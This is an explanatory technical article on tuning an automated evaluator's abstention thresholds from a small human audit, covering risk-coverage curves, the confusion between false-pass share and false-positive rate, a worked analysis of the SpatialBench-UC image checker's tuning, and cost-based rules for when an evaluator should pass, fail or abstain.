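# Setting an automated evaluator's thresholds from a small human audit: false passes, error and coverage

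## Evaluators that can abstain, and what a human audit measures

An automated evaluator is a program or model that judges the outputs of an AI system in place of a person. Some evaluators are checkers, which apply fixed rules, such as running a test suite on code or comparing the positions of two objects in a generated image. Others are judges, which are language models instructed to grade. An evaluator gives each item a verdict, normally pass or fail. Many evaluators also attach a confidence score to each verdict and withhold the verdict when the score is below a threshold. One way to set the threshold is to have people label a small sample, called the audit, which often contains 200 to 500 items. Whoever sets the threshold then compares these labels with the evaluator's verdicts and keeps the setting that best balances wrong passes, errors of all kinds and items without a verdict.

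Human labels remain the reference, so the main argument for automation is that it saves time and money. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with the task of comparing one million pairs of model outputs, which would be impractical for human annotators. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes human grading as the gold standard, but slow and expensive. It recommends rule-based graders where they are sufficient, model graders elsewhere, and people for occasional validation.

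Automated verdicts can differ widely from human ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four open-source maintainers review 296 patches by AI agents for *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's automated tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some rejections concerned code quality and project conventions rather than function, so part of the gap is a difference in standards. An audit measures agreement with people on the question they answered, which may be broader than the one the evaluator was built for.

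Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) point out in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* that a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge or hallucinates gives no sign that its verdict is unreliable. The error then affects anything computed from the verdicts. Letting the judge abstain, giving neither a pass nor a fail, reveals some of these cases. Anthropic advises developers to let a judge answer "Unknown" when it has too little information. The image checker in *SpatialBench-UC* (Rostane, 2026) abstains when, for example, its object detector has not found one of the two objects in the prompt.

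A benchmark can report undecided items as undecided, while other systems pass them on for further judgment. Badshah and colleagues have the judge try again with web search results and a separate threshold, then flag any items that are still uncertain for human review. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) accept a fast judge's confident verdicts and send the rest to a slower reasoning model. With a threshold fixed in advance, this combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 held-out pairs and cost 41% as much. It worked less well on pairs in which style was meant to mislead the judge.

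### From a score to a verdict

The evaluator produces a provisional verdict and a confidence score. If the score is at least τ, the confidence threshold, the provisional verdict stands; otherwise, the item is undecided. Raising τ can move an item from pass or fail to undecided, but it can never turn a pass into a fail.

The range of confidence scores depends on how an evaluator computes them. Suppose a judge gives a probability p that an output is acceptable. It passes the output when p is above one half, and its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. An output with p = 0.15 then fails with confidence 0.85. One with p = 0.60 passes with confidence 0.60, and a τ of 0.7 would withhold that verdict. Confidence on this scale is never below 0.5, so a τ of 0.3 would withhold nothing. Checkers like Rostane's compute their scores from other inputs and use the whole range from 0 to 1.

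A variant puts two cut-offs on a single score. In *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example from the documentation of the MAPIE software library, the score is the probability that an answer contains a hallucination. The judge returns "hallucinated" above the upper cut-off and "not hallucinated" below the lower one, and abstains in between. This lets a designer require stronger evidence for one verdict than for the other, which a single τ on confidence does not allow.

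Once people have labelled the items, every item falls into one cell of a table:

| | People pass it | People fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator passes it | A (correct pass) | B (false pass) |
| Evaluator fails it | C (false fail) | D (correct fail) |
| Evaluator is undecided | E | F |

With N for the total number of items, four quantities follow:

- coverage = (A + B + C + D) / N, the fraction of items with a pass or fail verdict;
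- risk = (B + C) / (A + B + C + D), the fraction of decided items on which the evaluator disagrees with the human label;
- false-pass share = B / (A + B), the fraction of the evaluator's passes that people fail;
- false-positive rate = B / (B + D + F), the fraction of human-failed items that the evaluator passes.

Risk leaves out undecided items, so an evaluator could bring its risk close to zero by deciding only a handful of easy cases. A risk figure therefore means little without the coverage beside it. Risk also counts false passes and false fails equally, which can hide errors that all go in one direction. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents hold back when they should, the judge disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 4 of 200 responses, a risk of 2%. In all four, the judge credited the agent with holding back when the majority said it had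 not.

For many uses the false pass is the worse mistake. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), which grades automatic repairs of conflicting code edits, treats it as the fatal one because it inflates every success rate computed from the verdicts. The judge in that work made no false passes on 292 human-labelled items. However, it made many false fails, passing only 64.6% of the repairs that people had found acceptable, so success rates from such a judge tend to be too low.

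### Two quantities under the name "FPR"

The false-pass share and the false-positive rate have the same numerator, B, and are easy to confuse, but their values can differ greatly. Suppose a good system produces 1,000 outputs, of which people pass 900 and fail 100. An evaluator that never abstains passes 855 of the 900 good outputs and 40 of the 100 bad ones. Its false-positive rate is 40/100, or 40%, while its false-pass share is 40/895, or about 4.5%.

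Now give the same evaluator a weak system, with 100 good outputs in 1,000. At unchanged rates it passes 95 good outputs and 360 bad ones. The false-positive rate is still 40%, but the false-pass share is now 360/455, or 79%. In general, if g is the fraction of outputs that people pass, TPR the fraction of those that the evaluator passes, and FPR the false-positive rate, then without abstentions

false-pass share = (1 − g) · FPR / [g · TPR + (1 − g) · FPR].

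This is one minus the usual formula for precision, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives in the same terms. The false-pass share therefore depends on both the evaluator and the system being evaluated, so an audit of one system's outputs does not establish the share for another system.

Overall accuracy does not help here. An evaluator that passed everything would agree with people on 90% of the good system's outputs but have a false-positive rate of 100%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that a judge that accepts most answers looks accurate when most answers are right. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes something close to this in practice, where a judge monitoring transaction agents in live use caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns under study. If defects are rare,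 the false-pass share of such a judge can still be small.

Authors use "FPR" or "false-positive rate" for both quantities. In Choi and colleagues it is the fraction of incorrect answers that the judge accepts, which is the standard statistical meaning. In Rostane it is the fraction of the evaluator's passes that people judge to be failures. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also divides by what the evaluator reports. Its rate is the share of an AI reviewer's flags on clean copies of papers that a panel judged clearly false. In that study, changing the prompt cut one model's false flags from 12 to 9 and its total flags from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%. An appendix to *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* uses "false positive rate" to introduce the share of test-passing patches that maintainers would merge, which is one minus the false-pass share.

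Badshah and colleagues use "false discovery rate" for the error rate among all accepted verdicts, which is risk as defined above. In statistics, the term normally means the share of positive verdicts that are false. "Positive" can also refer to a fail rather than a pass. A content moderator's positive verdict is a flag, so its false positive is a false fail, and a harm it misses is a false pass. It is therefore safest to check the denominator of any published rate.

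### An example audit and its risk-coverage curve

The following audit is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. People have labelled each of 200 items as a clear pass or fail, and each item counts once.

| τ | Passes (false) | Fails (false) | Undecided | Coverage | Risk | False-pass share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84 (4) | 36 (4) | 80 | 120/200 = 60% | 8/120 = 6.7% | 4/84 = 4.8% |
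| 0.5 | 72 (2) | 28 (3) | 100 | 100/200 = 50% | 5/100 = 5.0% | 2/72 = 2.8% |
| 0.7 | 60 (1) | 20 (1) | 120 | 80/200 = 40% | 2/80 = 2.5% | 1/60 = 1.7% |

The table omits the false-positive rate because it depends on how many of the undecided items people failed, which these counts do not show. On the decided items alone, the rate at τ = 0.3 would be 4/36, or 11%, more than twice the false-pass share in the same row.

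Risk is 2.5% at 40% coverage, 5.0% at 50% and 6.7% at 60%, which gives three points on a risk-coverage curve. A full curve has a point for every value of τ at which some item changes status. If the confidence score carried no information, withholding low-scoring items would be the same as withholding items at random, and the curve would be flat on average. Here risk rises with coverage, so wrong verdicts do tend to have lower scores than right ones.

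Lowering τ from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 20 decided items, or ten points of coverage, and 3 of them are wrong. Lowering it again to 0.3 adds another 20, also with 3 errors. Each new batch therefore has an error rate of 15%, although the risk over all decided items never exceeds 6.7%. The first batch contains one false pass and two false fails, while the second contains two false passes and one false fail. Someone who cares mainly about false passes would see more harm in the second step than the risk column shows.

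### Ranking errors and stating probabilities

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the "reject option", which lets a classifier decline to answer, to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow's 1970 paper derived the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections, and the rejection threshold that follows from given penalties for each. The derivation assumes that the true class probabilities are known, but they usually are not (*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, 2010).

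According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener found the penalty for a rejection too hard to quantify in many cases, so in 2010 they studied the trade-off between risk and coverage without it. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied this approach to deep networks by adding a threshold on a confidence score to an already trained classifier. The error depended heavily on the choice of score. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was about 10% with one score and more than 20% with another.

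*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two standard ways to choose a point on a curve: fix a maximum risk and maximise coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and minimise risk. Another way is to minimise the composite objective J, a weighted sum of false-pass share, risk and lost coverage, which again requires deciding how much each one counts.

None of these choices requires the confidence score to be calibrated. A calibrated score matches how often verdicts are right, so verdicts with a score of 0.8 agree with people 80% of the time. Geifman and El-Yaniv stress that, for a threshold, the score only has to put items in a sensible order. Squaring every score in the example audit changes the threshold from 0.7 to 0.49, but the evaluator still decides the same 80 items and makes the same two errors. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized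 Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) states the general result that a strictly increasing rescaling leaves the whole risk-coverage curve unchanged.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested this on language models that moderate content. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted constant, cut the calibration error of the general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision or ranking. Good calibration also does not guarantee a useful ranking. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but with the less confident half of its verdicts withheld, it was still wrong on 24.7% of the rest. Gemma-2-9B had a higher calibration error but was wrong on 8.4%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that temperature scaling can slightly reorder items and so bring small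 gains, but the order does not change when there are only two possible verdicts and one constant for all items.

Improving the curve requires a better confidence score. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's own probabilities overestimated its agreement with people on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons. They then prompted the model several times, each time with examples from a different human annotator, and used the averaged answers as the confidence score. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.217 to 0.095. The probability that a correct verdict scores above a wrong one also rose, from 0.64 to 0.72. This improvement in ranking is the one that lets an evaluator decide more items at the same risk.

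Calibration makes the threshold easier to interpret. If scores are calibrated, the verdicts kept at τ = 0.9 are right about 90% of the time or more, so someone could pick τ from a tolerable error rate. Raw scores can differ greatly from actual accuracy. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a pilot in which GPT-6 Luna, a language model, had to pick the right legal holding from a list or abstain if none fitted. It picked one in 60% of the items that had no right answer, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 0.91. Abstaining below a stated confidence of 0.90 still removed many of them, but establishing that 0.90 was a useful threshold required labelled data.

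## A worked case: tuning the SpatialBench-UC image checker

SpatialBench-UC measures whether image generators follow instructions about where to place objects. A typical prompt asks for a photo of a cat to the left of a chair, and a rule-based checker passes the image, fails it or abstains. Rostane tuned this checker on 200 human-labelled images. The paper gives the objective, the values searched and the results before and after tuning, so readers can work out which parts of the procedure affected the outcome.

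The basic method predates Rostane's benchmark. Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation*, used computer vision to locate objects in generated images and compare their positions. They tested six generators on 25,280 sentences about pairs of common objects. Rostane's benchmark is much smaller, and its main addition is a checker that can abstain. The checker records a reason for each abstention and a confidence score for every image.

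### Prompts, generators and images

The benchmark's 200 prompts combine 50 pairs of objects with four relations: left of, right of, above and below. Each prompt has a partner that describes the same scene with the roles swapped, so "A left of B" goes with "B right of A". All the prompts follow one simple template, so differences in style don't affect the comparison.

Rostane compares three generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives only the text prompt. BoxDiff uses the same model but steers each object towards a chosen box in the image, without further training. GLIGEN, built on Stable Diffusion 1.4, also takes the boxes as input. Each generator produced four images per prompt from different random seeds, for 800 images each and 2,400 in total. Every image is 512 by 512 pixels.

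These generators date from 2022 and 2023, so their pass rates are little evidence of how current systems perform. *Everything in Its Place* tested 23 more recent models on long prompts with ten spatial questions each and found that higher-order spatial reasoning was still a main weakness. Rostane's work is of interest here for the tuning, which would run the same way on images from any generator.

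### From an image to a verdict

The checker first runs Faster R-CNN, an object detector that recognises a fixed list of object types. The detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a score. The checker ignores boxes that score too low or cover less than 0.5% of the image, an area of about 36 by 36 pixels. For each of the two objects in the prompt, it keeps the highest-scoring box that remains.

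It then measures how far apart the centres of the two boxes are. For left and right, the normalised distance is

d = (horizontal centre of A − horizontal centre of B) / image width.

A negative d means A is to the left of B. For above and below, the checker uses the vertical centres and the image height. If d is within a margin m of zero, the checker abstains. Otherwise, the sign of d determines whether the image passes or fails.

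One image in the paper, for the prompt "chair left of dog", shows the effect of the margin. Its d is 0.054, which puts the chair's centre about 28 pixels to the right of the dog's. The checker would fail the image with m = 0.05, but it abstains with m = 0.10, the value Rostane eventually chose.

The checker has five reasons for abstaining:

- missing: it has no usable box for at least one object;
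- ambiguous: several boxes for the same type of object have scores within 0.1 of each other;
- high overlap: for left and right only, the area shared by the two boxes is more than half the area they cover together;
- near boundary: d is within the margin;
- unstable: the verdict does not hold up well enough when the checker slightly brightens, darkens, blurs or resizes the image.

The last of these never occurred in Rostane's runs. The first can mean either that the generator left the object out or that the detector missed it. An image with no dog thus counts as undecided, although a user who asked for a dog would call it a failure. Undecided images still lower the generator's pass rate, because Rostane divides the number of passes by all 800 images.

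### The confidence score

The confidence score combines four components, each between 0 and 1:

confidence = det^0.4 · geom^0.3 · stab^0.2 · agree^0.1.

This is a weighted geometric mean. Because it multiplies the components, one very low value pulls the whole score down further than it would in an ordinary average. (Rostane adds a constant ε to each component before multiplying.)

Detection strength, det, is the square root of the product of the two boxes' scores. The geometric component, geom, is (|d| − m) / 0.15, limited to between 0 and 1, so it is 0 at the edge of the margin and reaches 1 when |d| exceeds m by 0.15. Stability, stab, comes from the tests with altered images. Agreement, agree, comes from a second detector, Grounding DINO, which searches for objects by text description. This detector affects only the confidence score, not the verdict. If it fails, agree is set to a neutral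 0.5.

Suppose the two boxes score 0.9 and 0.8, d is −0.16 and m is 0.10. Then det is 0.85 and geom is 0.4. If stab and agree are both 1, the confidence is 0.71, just above a threshold of 0.7. If the second detector had failed, the confidence would be 0.66, and the checker would withhold the verdict at that threshold.

For images on which the detectors agree, a threshold of τ = 0.7 acts mostly as a second, wider margin on the distance between the objects' centres. A weak detection alone cannot bring the confidence below 0.7, because Faster R-CNN discards boxes that score below 0.5. Any decided image therefore has a det of at least 0.5, which contributes a factor of at least 0.5^0.4 = 0.76. A small distance can bring the confidence below 0.7 even when the other three components are at 1. In that case geom has to be at least 0.30 to reach the threshold, which at m = 0.10 requires the centres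 to be about 0.146 of the image apart, or 75 pixels instead of 51.

Rostane does not claim that the score is calibrated.

### The audit and the objective

One annotator labelled 200 of the 2,400 images as pass, fail or undecidable. An image was undecidable if the relation was unclear, for instance because an object was missing or the two were almost level. Rostane stratified the sample by generator, relation and checker verdict, and spread it across levels of confidence where possible. An equal split across the 36 combinations would have put five or six images in each, but this was impossible because the checker failed only three GLIGEN images in total.

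The tuning minimises

J = 10 · (false-pass share) + 2 · risk + 0.5 · (1 − coverage),

with all three quantities computed on the audited images:

- false-pass share is the fraction of the checker's passes with confidence of at least τ that the annotator failed;
- risk is the fraction of verdicts with confidence of at least τ that disagree with the annotator, leaving out images the annotator found undecidable;
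- coverage is the fraction of all 200 audited images that have a pass or fail verdict with confidence of at least τ.

The weights give false passes the largest penalty. Coverage here is measured on a stratified sample, so it may differ from coverage over the 2,400 images.

The terms also treat human "undecidable" labels differently. Suppose the checker passes 60 audited images, of which the annotator fails 1 and finds 10 undecidable. Under Rostane's wording of the definition, the false-pass share is 1/60, although only 50 of those images have a clear human label. The denominator for risk excludes the 10 undecidable images.

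In the example audit, where every human label is clear, J is 0.81 at τ = 0.3, 0.63 at τ = 0.5 and 0.52 at τ = 0.7. The last value is the sum 10 · 1/60 + 2 · 2/80 + 0.5 · 120/200. The strictest of the three thresholds has the lowest J, but the calculation doesn't show whether J would be lower still at 0.8.

### The search and the values it selected

Rostane tried every combination of four margins, three detection thresholds and three confidence thresholds, 36 settings in all, and computed J for each one.

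| Setting | Chosen value | Alternatives tried |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold τ | 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Margin m | 0.10 | 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 |
| Detection threshold | 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.4 |

The selected margin, 0.10, and τ, 0.7, are both the strictest values in the search, so J may still be falling at that edge of the grid, and a wider search might have found a lower value. Margins of 0.12 and 0.15 and thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 would have been natural additions. The result shows that the selected values were the best of those tried, not that they strike the balance between errors and coverage that the weights were meant to set. The two parameters also overlap, because raising m lowers geom, and with it the confidence of every image whose objects are less than 0.15 beyond the margin. A larger m therefore makes a given τ stricter as well.

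The detection threshold made no difference to the primary detector, as Rostane acknowledges. Faster R-CNN, as configured here, discards every box that scores below 0.5 before the checker applies its own threshold, and all three values searched were below 0.5. The second detector discards boxes below 0.35, so the selected value of 0.2 must have given the same results as 0.3 on every image. A search that keeps the first of several tied settings would return 0.2. If 0.4 made no difference to the second detector either, the 36 settings amount to 12 different ones.

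Testing the detection threshold properly would require lowering the detector's own cutoff and rerunning the detector. That might recover some of the missing objects, which account for most abstentions, but it would probably also add spurious boxes and ambiguous cases.

### Results before and after tuning

These are the checker's verdicts on all 2,400 images, with 800 per generator:

| Generator | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Coverage before | Coverage after | Change in coverage (points) |
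|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompt only | 14.5% | 11.8% | 28.4% | 23.8% | −4.63 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with BoxDiff | 41.1% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 42.5% | −0.88 |
| GLIGEN | 51.8% | 51.6% | 52.1% | 52.0% | −0.12 |

With 800 images per generator, the percentages convert to whole numbers of images. Before tuning, the checker decided 227 prompt-only images, 347 from BoxDiff and 417 from GLIGEN. Afterwards it decided 190, 340 and 416. Tuning therefore reduced the number of decided images by 45 out of 2,400. Of those 45, 29 had been passes and 16 fails.

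The change was small overall but uneven across generators. The prompt-only generator lost 22 of its 116 passes, or 19%, while GLIGEN lost 1 of 414. GLIGEN's pass rate rose from 3.6 to 4.4 times that of the prompt-only generator. The share of prompts for which at least one of the four images passed fell from 40.5% to 34.0% for the prompt-only generator and did not change for GLIGEN. All three generators had the same settings, so the difference probably comes from where they place objects. BoxDiff and GLIGEN work from boxes, which tend to keep the objects clearly apart, so a wider margin removes few of their images.

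These figures don't show whether the 22 withheld passes were mistakes. If most were correct, the tuning made the weakest generator look worse than it is. If most were false passes, the earlier figure was too high.

The pass rate among decided images changed little. It went from 51.1% to 49.5% for the prompt-only generator and from 94.8% to 95.0% for BoxDiff, and stayed at 99.3% for GLIGEN. These rates are based on the checker's verdicts, so GLIGEN's 99.3% means that the checker failed 3 of the 416 images it decided. A person might have failed more.

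### Whether the confidence threshold affected the results

Rostane breaks down the undecided images after tuning by the checker's reason, as a percentage of all images:

| Generator | Missing | Ambiguous | High overlap | Near boundary | Unstable | All undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 56.00 | 9.12 | 0.25 | 10.88 | 0.00 | 76.25 |
| BoxDiff | 45.75 | 7.88 | 0.75 | 3.12 | 0.00 | 57.50 |
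| GLIGEN | 38.25 | 9.62 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 48.00 |

In each row, the five reasons add up to the whole undecided rate, apart from rounding, which leaves no share for images that the checker left undecided because their confidence was below 0.7. This suggests that the main results do not apply τ.

The rest of the paper supports that reading. τ does not appear in the rules for reaching a verdict or in the list of tuned checker parameters, which does include the margin and the detection threshold. The paper also defines coverage differently in two places. In J, an image is covered only if its confidence is at least τ, while in the main results any pass or fail counts. GLIGEN's figures fit too, since GLIGEN lost one decided image in the tuning and has exactly one image in the near-boundary column.

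Rostane writes that the larger margin and the selected confidence threshold together reduce risk and coverage. That is true of the risk-coverage curve on the audited images, where τ varies, but it does not appear to describe the main results table. If any image in the released per-image outputs has a pass or fail verdict and a confidence below 0.7, the table did not apply the threshold.

The paper's mean confidence figures put a rough limit on how much τ could have lowered coverage. Over all images, including undecided ones, the means are 0.206 for the prompt-only generator, 0.395 for BoxDiff and 0.506 for GLIGEN. Undecided images score zero or close to it, with the possible exception of the eight with too much overlap, so decided images must average about 0.87, 0.93 and 0.97. Any verdict below τ = 0.7 falls at least 0.3 short of full confidence, so applying that threshold could have lowered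 coverage by at most about 10 points for each of the first two generators and 5 for GLIGEN. The 10-point limit for the prompt-only generator is more than twice the drop that Rostane reports.

If τ played no part in the table and the detection threshold did not affect the primary detections, the margin was the only one of the three tuned parameters that changed the published verdicts. It accounts for 113 of the 1,454 undecided images, or 8%. Missing objects account for 1,120, or 77%, and no setting in the search could have changed that number.

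The checker's setting was selected using J, which measures false passes only among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.7, whereas the main table counts passes at any confidence, 830 in total. Even a very low false-pass share at the selected setting would not carry over to those 830 passes, because they include the ones with the lowest confidence.

### Missing figures and acknowledged limits

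Rostane does not print the value of J for any setting, or the false-pass share, risk and coverage used to calculate it. The paper also omits how many audited images the annotator passed, failed or found undecidable. It plots risk-coverage curves for the checker before and after tuning. It shows one example of a false pass, a BoxDiff image for "chair above dog", but does not give the total. A reader therefore cannot tell how many false passes separated the selected setting from the next best, or whether any setting was clearly best.

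Others should be able to recover much of this from the released files, which include the sample, the human labels, the checker's output for each image and a folder of results from the search. At the selected margin, the labels and confidence scores are enough to compute J for any τ, including values above 0.7. Repeating the full search also requires the images.

Rostane concedes that the benchmark partly measures how easily a detector trained on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, can find the objects. Parolari (2026), in *Benchmarking Layout Guided Diffusion*, checked a detector more directly by comparing its boxes with hand-drawn ones on 448 generated images. The two behaved similarly, though people located objects slightly more precisely. This gives some support to measuring positions from detected boxes, but the detector and the task differ from Rostane's, and close agreement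 on boxes does not show how often a pass or fail verdict is right.

Rostane also notes that a single annotator provided all the labels, so agreement between annotators can't be measured, and that the benchmark covers only four relations between two objects. The most important limitation for the tuning is that the same 200 images were used to choose the settings and to draw the tuned checker's risk-coverage curve. Some of the selected setting's advantage may come from chance features of those images, so its risk on new images is probably somewhat higher than the curve shows. For future work, Rostane recommends larger audits with several annotators and a separate set of images for validation.

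## What the weights in the objective mean and how to choose them

Rostane gives no reason for weighting false-pass share, risk and lost coverage by 10, 2 and 0.5. False-pass share is a fraction of the passes, risk is a fraction of the decided items, and lost coverage is a fraction of the whole audit, so the weights do not mean that one false pass is as bad as five other errors or twenty abstentions. A false pass also counts twice, because it raises both the false-pass share and the risk.

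### What a single mistake adds

At τ = 0.7 in the example audit, the evaluator passes 60 of the 200 items, fails 20 and leaves 120 undecided. If one of its correct passes had been a false pass instead, the false-pass share would rise by 1/60 and the risk by 1/80, so J would rise by 10/60 + 2/80 ≈ 0.192. Turning a correct fail into a false fail would raise J by 2/80 = 0.025, and one more abstention would raise it by 0.5/200 = 0.0025 through the coverage term. At this threshold, then, a false pass raises J as much as about 77 abstentions, and a false fail as much as 10.

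These exchange rates change with the threshold:

| τ | One more false pass | One more false fail | Abstentions per false pass | Abstentions per false fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.136 | 0.017 | 54 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.020 | 64 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 0.192 | 0.025 | 77 | 10 |

With N items in the audit, D of them decided and P of them passed, a false pass counts as much as 20·N/P + 4·N/D abstentions. The minimum is 24, for an evaluator that passes every item, and the value rises quickly as passes become rarer. If the evaluator passed 10 of 200 items and failed 70, one false pass would count as much as 410 abstentions. The same three weights therefore represent different priorities for weak and strong audited systems.

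The 0.0025 accounts for only the coverage term. Withholding a real verdict also shrinks the denominators of the other two terms. At τ = 0.7, withholding a correct pass raises J by 0.006, and withholding the single false pass lowers it by 0.189. Even if removing that false pass meant also withholding 53 of the 59 correct passes, J would still fall.

The relative penalties in J also don't have to match how much each outcome changes the published result. A good image lowers Rostane's headline pass rate by the same amount whether the checker fails it or abstains. But in the example at τ = 0.7, a false fail counts ten times as much in J as an abstention.

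### The score for deciding nothing

An evaluator that abstains on every item has no passes and no decided items, so its false-pass share and risk are both 0/0. If the tuning program sets undefined rates to zero, total abstention scores J = 0.5. Any other setting beats that score only if

10 · (false-pass share) + 2 · risk < 0.5 · coverage.

This is a demanding condition. At full coverage, a false-pass share of 5% would use up the whole allowance before risk added anything. At 40% coverage the limit is 2%. None of the three thresholds in the example audit meets the condition, although their error rates look respectable. The table gives J for each of them under Rostane's weights and two other sets, in the order false-pass share, risk, lost coverage:

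| Setting | 10 : 2 : 0.5 | 1 : 1 : 1 | 2 : 2 : 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.3 | 0.810 | 0.514 | 0.429 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.628 | 0.578 | 0.406 |
| τ = 0.7 | 0.517 | 0.642 | 0.383 |
| Undecided on everything | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Under Rostane's weights, the best evaluator is one that never gives a verdict. With equal weights, the loosest of the three thresholds scores best, and all three beat total abstention. The third set keeps Rostane's low weight on coverage but cuts the weight on false passes to a fifth. With these weights, τ = 0.7 is again the best threshold, but its score is now well below 0.5. Among these three rows, the large weight on false passes therefore affects whether any threshold beats total abstention, but not which threshold scores best.

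Excluding total abstention because 0/0 has no value doesn't remove the problem. An evaluator that decides only its most confident item, and gets it right, has a false-pass share of zero, a risk of zero and a coverage of 1/200. Its J is 0.4975, which is also better than all three rows.

Without Rostane's values of J, readers can't tell whether the chosen setting scored below 0.5. With these weights, a search over stricter values could select an evaluator that decides almost nothing. The results of such a search should include total abstention as a baseline.

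### Adding up the cost of each item

The difficulty comes from weighting rates. The alternative is to give each outcome a price and add up the prices over all items. Let b be the cost of a false pass, f the cost of a false fail and a the cost of an abstention, with correct verdicts free. The average cost per item is

(b · false passes + f · false fails + a · undecided items) / N.

All outcomes now have the same denominator, so their relative penalties are the same at every threshold. With b = 10, f = 2 and a = 0.5, a false pass counts as much as 20 abstentions. The average loss per item in the example audit is then 0.44 at τ = 0.3, 0.38 at τ = 0.5 and 0.36 at τ = 0.7, compared with 0.50 for abstaining on every item. These weights still select τ = 0.7, but as penalties per outcome they also imply that the evaluator is worth using.

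A cost per item leads directly to a rule for each verdict. Suppose the evaluator is about to pass an item, and the probability that people would fail it is q. Passing it costs q · b on average, and abstaining costs a. Passing is cheaper when

q < a / b.

This is Chow's rule, a rejection threshold from 1970, applied to passes. With a = 0.5 and b = 10, the evaluator should pass an item only if the probability of a false pass is below 5%. By the same reasoning, it should fail an item only if the probability of a false fail is below a / f, which is 25% here. If p is the probability that people would pass the item, the evaluator passes it above p = 0.95, fails it below p = 0.25 and abstains in between. This requires two cut-offs on one score rather than a single τ, as with the hallucination judge in the MAPIE documentation, which also uses two.

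Abstention is useful only if there is a gap between the cut-offs, which requires a/b + a/f to be less than 1. If the abstention weight a is too large for that, the evaluator should decide every item and pass those where p exceeds b / (b + f), which is 0.83 with the weights above.

The objective J also implies a limit on q, but that limit varies with τ. At τ = 0.7 in the example, withholding a pass lowers J on average if the pass has more than about a 3% probability of being false. At τ = 0.3, the limit is about 7%. The limit is higher when the evaluator's passes are worse, so a pass has to be more doubtful before withholding it improves the averages. With a fixed penalty per item, the limit would not rise in this way.

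*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form of the rule, which accepts a prediction when its expected loss is below the loss assigned to rejecting it, and rejects it when its expected loss is above. When the two are equal, either choice is equally good. The true probabilities are usually unknown, so in practice the cut-off has to come from labelled data.

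A test on IT support tickets shows both the rule and this complication. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) assigns a penalty of 0 for sending a ticket to the right queue, 1 for having a person sort it and 5 for sending it to the wrong queue. Automatic routing is then worthwhile only if the chosen queue has at least a 0.80 probability of being right. Gupta tried five confidence thresholds for a simple text classifier on 4,784 labelled tickets, and the average penalty was lowest at 0.60 rather than 0.80. On 9,567 other tickets, the 0.60 threshold gave an average penalty of 0.472, compared with 0.763 when the classifier routed everything. The share of all tickets sent to the wrong queue fell from 15.3% to 3.5%, and people sorted 29.5%.

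The difference between 0.60 and 0.80 comes from the classifier's confidence scale. Gupta's coverage and accuracy figures imply that the classifier was right on about 73% of tickets scored between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 85% of those scored between 0.6 and 0.7. So accuracy crossed 80% at a score of roughly 0.6, where the search had put the threshold. Chow's rule gave the correct probability, but the labels were needed to find the matching score.

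Gupta also tested eight combinations of language model and prompt, with models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. None was right on more than 47.7% of tickets. After Gupta used labelled tickets to convert the models' stated confidence into probabilities, seven of the eight combinations never reached a probability of 0.80 on the 1,000 test tickets, so the rule sent every ticket to a person. The eighth routed 19 tickets, all correctly. This shows that, with these weights, the confidence scores could not identify enough reliable verdicts to justify automation. The prompts gave the queue names without definitions, so the result applies to that set-up rather than to the models in general.

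### Finding the prices

For an evaluator whose undecided items go to people, time is often the easiest unit. Suppose a review takes 3 minutes, a false fail causes 12 minutes of needless rework, and a false pass takes 60 minutes to find and repair later. These invented figures have the ratio 10 : 2 : 0.5, and they give the numbers a concrete meaning that they lack in J. Over the 200 items of the example audit the costs are:

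- τ = 0.3: 4 · 60 + 4 · 12 + 80 · 3 = 528 minutes;
- τ = 0.5: 2 · 60 + 3 · 12 + 100 · 3 = 456 minutes;
- τ = 0.7: 1 · 60 + 1 · 12 + 120 · 3 = 432 minutes;
- people review everything: 200 · 3 = 600 minutes.

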